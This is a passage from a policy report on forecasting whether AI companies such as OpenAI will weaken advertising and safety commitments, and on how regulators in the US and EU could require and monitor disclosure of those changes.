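Among the 16 past changes at Facebook, Google and YouTube, signs in the wording or the product preceded five of the eight weakenings and two of the eight strengthenings. The likelihood ratio is (5/8) / (2/8) = 2.5. A forecast of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. If such signs appear, multiplying by 2.5 raises the odds to 0.278, which is a probability of 0.278 / 1.278, or 22%.

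If no sign has appeared, the forecast should go down. In the same 16 cases, the likelihood ratio for the absence of a sign is (3/8) / (6/8) = 0.5, which would lower a 10% forecast to about 5%. Forecasters who update only when they see something worrying will overestimate the probability on average.

The 22% depends heavily on the ratio. Two of the five hits were doubtful, and without them the ratio is 1.5 and the forecast 14%. The false-alarm rate is even less certain because it leaves out uneventful periods. If such signs appeared before only 10% of uneventful quarters, the ratio would be 6.25 and the forecast 41%. Publishing "about 20%, and plausibly between 14% and 41%" would be more honest than publishing only 22%.

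The base rate also depends on how much time is left. If the help page changes on 20 January instead, only half the period is left, and the base rate for the remaining six weeks is 4.9%. The same likelihood ratio raises that to 11%. A forecaster who applied the ratio to the original 10% would overestimate the risk by a factor of two.

### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios when several signs appear together can mislead. In the 16 cases, signs in the wording have a ratio of 3 and signs in the product have a ratio of 2. Multiplying them gives 6, which would raise a 10% forecast to 40%.

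But multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among cases with the same outcome, one sign is equally likely whether or not the other appears. In the past cases, the two signs tended to appear together. Both were present before two of the eight weakenings and one of the eight strengthenings, so the ratio for the pair is 2, and the forecast should rise to only 18%. All three cases happened at Facebook between December 2009 and May 2010, when the company was pushing users to make more information public. That push produced both the new wording and the new settings, so the second sign added little to the first. Three cases are too few to establish the true ratio, but they show how far off the product could be.

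A forecast for ChatGPT's health rule could easily count one event as three pieces of evidence: OpenAI ended the default block in April, its help page now has "personal health" where the launch post has "health", and trade publications have reported the difference. The April change is also the single loss behind the 10% base rate, so using it again as a warning sign would double-count it.

Signs of commercial pressure overlap in the same way. A revenue target, a planned share listing and a wider range of health advertisers may all reflect the same need for income. A practical rule is to group the signs by likely cause and use only the strongest from each group. For any further sign, the forecaster should ask how surprising it is given the others.

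### Scoring the forecasts

After the deadline, the Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a forecast *p* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)².

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The 10% forecast that OpenAI will weaken the health rule will score 0.01 if OpenAI leaves the rule alone and 0.81 if OpenAI weakens it. The usual measure for several forecasts is their average score.

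For example, on 10 August 2026 OpenAI's rules barred advertisements in twelve categories: adult content, alcohol and tobacco, counterfeit goods, gambling, graphic content, individual job and housing listings, politics, recreational drugs, scams, sensitive topics, unsupported wellness claims and legal services. (This assumes that the categories in the November policy already applied in August, since the changelog mentions no additions.) Three months later, OpenAI had loosened only the rule on legal services. A forecaster who gave all twelve the same probability of loosening would have scored as follows.

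| Probability given to each category | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.083 |
| 5% | 0.078 |
| 8% | 0.076 |
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 83% | 0.634 |

The last row shows the result for a forecaster who takes the probability that at least one rule will loosen and applies it to every rule. The first three rows are almost identical, even though a forecast of 0% expresses certainty and was wrong about legal services. Twelve questions are enough to reveal a gross error but too few to distinguish between reasonable forecasters. Two of the categories, counterfeit goods and scams, were also never in real doubt, and such easy questions improve everyone's average.

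It can take hundreds of questions to tell which of two forecasters is better. Suppose the true chance is 70% on every question, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 a question, but the standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.09. An 80% chance of detecting the advantage, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would require about 660 independent questions. No company has that many advertising rules, so forecasters have to pool questions about many companies and safeguards.

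For the same reason, Polymarket's 37% can't be called a bad forecast. It scored 0.40, worse than a 50% forecast would have, but events with a 37% chance do happen. A company's own announcement can be a worse guide. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would allow erotica in ChatGPT for "verified adults" from December 2025. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that, after repeated delays, the project still had no launch date. Anyone who had put a 95% chance on the change arriving by the end of 2025 would have scored 0.90.

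AI models may help when there are many questions to forecast. On the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who always answered 29% would have scored about 0.21. In a separate comparison, splitting questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. These were general questions, mostly about politics, regulation and markets, and a model that does well on them may do worse at predicting narrow edits to one company's policy.

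### Which cases go into the count

The base rate and the likelihood ratio both depend on which past cases a forecaster collects, and the notorious ones are the easiest to find. For example, 20 of 100 companies might weaken a safeguard while the other 80 keep theirs. If journalists wrote about 15 of the 20 but only 8 of the 80, a forecaster working from press coverage would find 23 cases and conclude that 65% of companies weaken a safeguard, when the true figure is 20%.

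Facebook, Google and YouTube are large, depend on advertising and have attracted years of criticism, so their record probably overstates how often an ordinary company loosens its rules. Their record may be a better guide to ChatGPT, which now also carries advertising on a large scale.

The remedy is to choose cases by a rule before looking at their outcomes. A forecaster could list every AI assistant with more than 50 million users on a given date, and every protection its developer had promised by then. The list would have to include dull cases, such as Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of advertisements and OpenAI's promise of paid plans without advertisements, which OpenAI kept when it extended advertising to 31 European countries.

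OpenAI announced that expansion on 18 August 2026. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) reports that on the same day the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards, after legal complaints that the chatbot had driven some users to suicide. Someone who followed only advertising news would have seen the growing commercial pressure but missed the stronger safeguards.

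Counting every edit as erosion overstates how often safeguards weaken. OpenAI's seven revisions would count as seven losses, although only two clearly were. This method also has no way to record a mixed revision such as Anthropic's of February 2026, which dropped the promise to pause but added regular risk reports. Williams and Freund fear that other developers will follow Anthropic by weakening their own commitments. If they do, those later cases will not be independent, and a base rate that treats them as independent will look more certain than it is.

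### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect what it predicts. If a well-known group gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would open health conversations to advertising, the company might drop the plan to avoid criticism. The forecast would then get a Brier score of 0.36 and look poor, although it had helped to protect users. A forecast could also make the change more likely. If everyone expects a company to break a rule, breaking it causes less surprise, and the company may decide that the damage to its reputation will be small.

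Some traders in a betting market may know or even control the answer. Fortune reported in May 2026 that a Google engineer faced federal charges for allegedly using the company's confidential data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket. Bets by insiders can make a price more accurate, but an employee who helps write an advertising policy could bet on the policy and profit by changing it.

Publishing a forecast may affect whether a company weakens the safeguard. Forecasters can limit this problem by stating their conditions, as in "10% if no regulator intervenes before March". They can also keep a randomly chosen half of their forecasts secret until the deadline, publishing only a hash of each to prove that they didn't alter it later. If companies weaken the safeguards with published forecasts less often than those with secret ones, publication is probably having an effect. With probabilities near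 10%, though, it would take hundreds of forecasts to detect the difference.

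## What regulators can require and monitor

Regulators can order a company to explain itself, while outside forecasters must rely on what it publishes. A European code and laws in three American states set duties for developers that change their safety frameworks, but none of these covers an assistant's advertising labels, privacy defaults or rules on where advertisements may appear.

### Duties when a safety framework changes

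| Rules | In force | What a developer must do after a change | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | Commission's powers began in August 2026 | Add a changelog on how and why the framework changed; give the update to the AI Office within five business days | Information requests, access to models, recalls |
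| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework duties and audits from January 2028 | Same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts these duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million the year before. They must follow the framework they publish, and only the state's attorney general can sue them if they don't. New York's duties are almost identical because lawmakers replaced much of their own text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE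 Act for Frontier AI Models*).

The European duties come from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories must also reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, their safeguards have become materially less effective. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. This requirement comes closer than any of the other rules to making companies check whether their own safeguards have eroded.

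Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

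An audit could still miss erosion. Zhu points out that an auditor who reads only the current framework accepts every earlier unannounced change as part of the baseline. Auditors should therefore begin with the version in force at the last audit.

All four sets of rules let a developer change its framework before explaining the change. In California, a developer could adopt a weaker framework on 1 March and publish it on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be comparing its conduct with the old framework.

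The rules also fall short because they require developers to give a reason for a revision but not to list what changed. California's law does not define "material modification," so developers have some freedom to decide which changes need a justification.

So far there is no sign that the duty to justify changes has made companies' accounts more complete. Zhu examined eight revisions, three from before January 2026 and five from after. On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes in the earlier revisions and 67% in the later ones. One of the later revisions came from Naver, a Korean company that California's law may not cover, but the figure is still 67% without it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

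### Who can act on labels, defaults and advertising

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A faint advertising label could mislead millions of people and still fall far short of that threshold. The European chapter is similarly limited because it applies to models that pose systemic risks, not to the products built on them.

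Other laws cover these safeguards, and the state AI laws leave them in place.

| Safeguard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising labels | FTC and state attorneys general, under bans on deceptive practices | National consumer authorities; the Commission, for services it has designated as very large |
| Privacy defaults and use of personal data | FTC, state attorneys general and California's privacy agency | National data protection authorities |
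| Rules on where advertisements may appear | FTC and state attorneys general, mainly when a company breaks its own promise | Consumer authorities, and data protection authorities if the company uses health data |
| Advertising to minors | FTC, especially over data from children under 13 | The Commission and national regulators, under platform law |

American consumer law deals better with broken promises than with weakened ones. If a company openly narrows a voluntary promise and then keeps the narrower version, the FTC may have little basis for objecting. It would probably have a stronger case if the older, stricter promise were still on a page that users read. For example, OpenAI's launch post still rules out ads near "health", although its policy now excludes only some health conversations.

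The FTC can order companies to answer questions in writing as part of a general study, without first alleging a violation. This makes it the most useful federal body for the monitoring described below.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that U.S. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven major AI companies in 2026 about their advertising safeguards. He also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors in chatbots.

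A company can ignore a letter from one senator, because only a committee or a full chamber can compel an answer. Any written replies would still give forecasters dated statements to compare with later policies.

The bill would turn a voluntary safeguard into a legal duty. Without it, OpenAI could drop its promise to keep advertisements out of under-18s' accounts by editing a web page. Minors who use ChatGPT without logging in would be hard to protect with or without the bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

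### Seven tools compared

| Tool | What it reveals | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to list every material change | What changed, and in which direction | Staff time; disputes about what is material | Covers the text, not the practice |
| Marked-up versions | Every edit | Almost nothing | Important edits are hard to find among trivial ones |
| Archived policies | What users could read on a given date | Low, and outsiders can do it | Someone has to read the changes |
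| Access to product-test results | What the company knew about a change's effects | Confidentiality; expert staff | The company may not have measured what matters |
| Regular label-recognition tests | Whether people can tell an advertisement from an answer | About 1,500 participants per survey | No information about the cause |
| Binding company orders | Whatever reports and assessments the order demands | Years of investigation | Covers only the conduct in the order |
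| Caps on advertising | Little beyond the number of advertisements | Lost revenue, and possibly a worse free service | No protection for labels or privacy |

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. OpenAI called its April change to the medical advertising rule a "more precise approach". Under a duty like Zhu's, the entry might read: "We removed the default block on advertisements in medical, legal and financial advice. Sensitive conversations are still excluded. This change weakens the commitment."

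A marked-up version is easier to produce and harder to manipulate, but it leaves the reader to judge what matters. In the revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings did not make the direction clear for two of the five material changes. ConductAtlas's automated comparison of an OpenAI page about its governance framework marks three modified sentences and one new one, but at least one of those edits only adds the page's title.

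Requiring both a list and a marked-up version would be better than requiring either alone, because readers could check the list against the markings. It would also prevent companies from choosing which revisions to document thoroughly. Anthropic, for example, did not publish a marked-up copy of its largest revision, in February 2026. In Europe, the AI Office could start without a new law, because it already receives each signatory's updates and can compare them with the changelogs.

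Regulators would learn things from test results that they could not learn from any policy. The public learned how revenue targets affected Google's search launches only because the government sued. A regulator with regular access could ask whether a new label raised clicks and whether anyone had measured how many users recognised the label. Illinois has a workable way to protect trade secrets. Its auditors see everything they reasonably need, but the developer may require them to read the material on its premises and make no copies.

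Label-recognition tests are probably the best-value way to monitor advertising. They measure the protection users actually get, and a regulator can run them without the company's cooperation. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recognition from 60% to 55%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a regulator would need about 1,530 people in each survey and would have to ask the same question each time.

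A binding order is the strongest tool, but regulators usually get one only after a safeguard has failed. Facebook's order also put almost no limits on new default settings. Regulators should reserve orders for companies that mislead them or repeat a violation.

### What a cap on advertising does to quality

Capping the number of advertisements seems the most direct protection, but advertising may pay for the free service. Ji and colleagues model this trade-off for a company with no competitors. The company sells several plans and chooses the price, amount of advertising and capability of each. Higher capability could mean a better model or a higher usage limit.

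Users differ in how much they value capability, from θ = 0 to θ = 1. Advertising intensity, α, also runs from 0 to 1. Advertising makes the assistant less useful, for instance by steering recommendations or by making people hold back private details. If the company supplies capability *q*, the user gets only

*q*(1 − δα),

where δ is the share of usefulness lost at full advertising. Better answers also make advertising more valuable to the company, at a rate λ. For users on plans with as much advertising as the cap allows, the company's most profitable choice is

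*q* = (2θ − 1)(1 − δα) + λα,

or zero if that is negative.

The paper's main example sets δ at 0.9 and λ at 0.5. The table applies the formulas to a user with θ = 0.4. Without advertising, this user would get nothing useful, because serving such users would cost the company more in lost premium sales than it earned. The last column is the total benefit to all users minus what they pay for their plans.

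| Cap on advertising intensity | Capability supplied | Useful capability | Total benefit to all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (1) | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.032 |
| 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.042 |
| Complete ban (0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

Tightening the cap from 1 to 0.78 cuts the capability the company pays for by almost a third, but this user gets twice as much out of that capability. Tightening the cap further reduces funding so much that the user becomes worse off again. Overall, users are about 55% better off with a cap of 0.78 than with no limit, and about 18% better off than with a ban.

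The cap can also help people who pay for the ad-free plan. When the cheaper plans are poor, the company can charge more for the ad-free plan without improving it. If the cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, the company has to offer ad-free subscribers a better deal.

Regulators cannot take a specific cap from these results, because Ji and colleagues chose the values to show that an intermediate cap can be best and did not measure them. A δ of 0.9 means that full advertising destroys nine-tenths of the assistant's usefulness, which seems far too high for labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. Their general proof that slightly tightening an unlimited regime helps users requires δ to be above 0.625 and λ to be large enough. The model also leaves out competitors, who might take users from a company that carried too much advertising.

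The model still gives good reason not to assume that less advertising is always better for users. A regulator considering a cap should first ask how much of the free service advertising pays for. After introducing the cap, it should check whether the free plan has become slower, more limited or less capable.

### A monthly monitoring routine

A small team at a consumer or privacy authority could monitor one assistant by collecting the same material each month.

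| What to collect | How | What counts as a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, help pages and launch posts | Saved copies, compared line by line | A weaker duty, a missing number or a new exception |
| Settings and labels | Fresh accounts for an adult and a teenager, plus a logged-out session, on phone and desktop | A new option, a changed default or a less visible label |
| Advertisements | 600 fixed conversations about illness that the policy excludes from advertising | Any advertisement |
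| The company's own account | Changelogs and announcements | A weakening that the company doesn't list |

If staff found a single sign in the wording or the product, they would save the evidence and repeat the check within a week, but they should not send an information request on that basis alone. They would send one if signs in both the wording and the product concerned the same safeguard in the same quarter.

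Either of two findings would justify a request on its own: a weakening that the company left out of its changelog, or advertising in excluded conversations that persists when staff repeat the test. Staff need to repeat the test because a few advertisements may appear by mistake. If one of the 600 conversations had an advertisement in the first month and nine had one later, the difference would probably be real, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

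Requiring two signs greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the team follows 20 safeguards, and each kind of sign appears by chance in 2% of quiet months. The team would send about nine needless requests a year if one sign were enough, but about one every three and a half years if it required both in the same quarter. Needless requests would be more frequent than that in practice, because one harmless redesign can change both the wording and the settings.

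The stricter rule would also have missed six of the eight past weakenings at Facebook, Google and YouTube, because both kinds of sign preceded only two of them. So the routine also includes direct tests for advertisements and a check of the changelog, which don't depend on early signs.

For example, suppose that in January 2027 OpenAI adds an exception for "everyday" conditions such as hay fever to its help page. In February, new accounts get an option called "wellness offers". Neither change proves that OpenAI has weakened its health rule, but together they meet the test, and the regulator asks for:

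- the old and new wording or settings, the dates they took effect and the users affected
- the reason for each change, with any research on safety or users behind it
- test results on clicks, revenue, complaints and whether people recognised the advertisements
- the executive who approved each change
- any further changes to the same safeguard planned for the next six months

The request should go to a named person. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require large developers to name three contacts for official inquiries, but these contacts only have to receive questions about the act itself and don't have to answer them. For advertising, a regulator could ask each company to name the executive in charge of the product, who would sign the reply within 30 days. Lawyers could help write the reply, but the person who can reverse the change should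 be responsible for it.

The regulator also has to decide which of its offices reads the reply. Consumer protection staff should handle questions about labels, and the privacy authority should handle questions about personal data. In Europe, changes to a safety framework should go to the AI Office.

After receiving the reply, staff would record whether the change was a correction, a weakening or a false alarm. If they published the totals each year, including requests where they found nothing wrong, forecasters would finally have a false-alarm rate that covers uneventful periods.

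### Objections to these duties

Disclosure rules may discourage companies from making ambitious promises. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so the safest framework for the company is one that promises little. If companies also had to list every weakening, they would risk embarrassment as well as fines.

Vague promises were common before California's law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. Many of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. The law gives companies little reason to be more specific.

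Regulators could reduce the problem by penalising companies for leaving weakenings off the list, but not for the weakenings themselves. They could also set minimum standards. The state laws name ten subjects that a framework must cover but let the developer decide the content. A company that adopted the best practice already in use at any of the twelve would score 54%, so a higher minimum should be achievable.

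Fixed rules may also keep bad rules in place. If a law had banned all advertisements near medical questions, OpenAI could not have allowed one for toothbrushes there. A required shade or border for advertising labels would make little sense for an assistant that speaks its answers. A fixed cap on advertising could become outdated as computing gets cheaper, which Ji and colleagues find changes both how much advertising a company wants to show and how much harm that advertising does.

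This is a good reason to regulate results where possible. A rule that at least 80% of users must recognise an advertisement, for example, would let the company choose the design and would also work for voice. But a company might stop improving its labels at 81%, so regulators would still need to watch the trend and set a date to review the rule. Duties to disclose changes carry less risk of this kind, because the company can still change its safeguards.

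The third worry, that companies will comply in form only, is the best supported by evidence. As Zhu warns, a company can meet a duty to justify changes by writing a paragraph that says they improve clarity, and it can hide a weakened safeguard among hundreds of marked edits.

Spot checks would make it riskier for a company to leave changes out of its changelog. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision left out 27 of 86 material changes. If a regulator had identified all 86 itself and checked ten at random against that account, it would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one omission. For a company that left out only one change in ten, the chance would be about 65%. Regulator staff would still have to read both versions closely enough to find the material changes, which takes far more time than filing the company's changelog.
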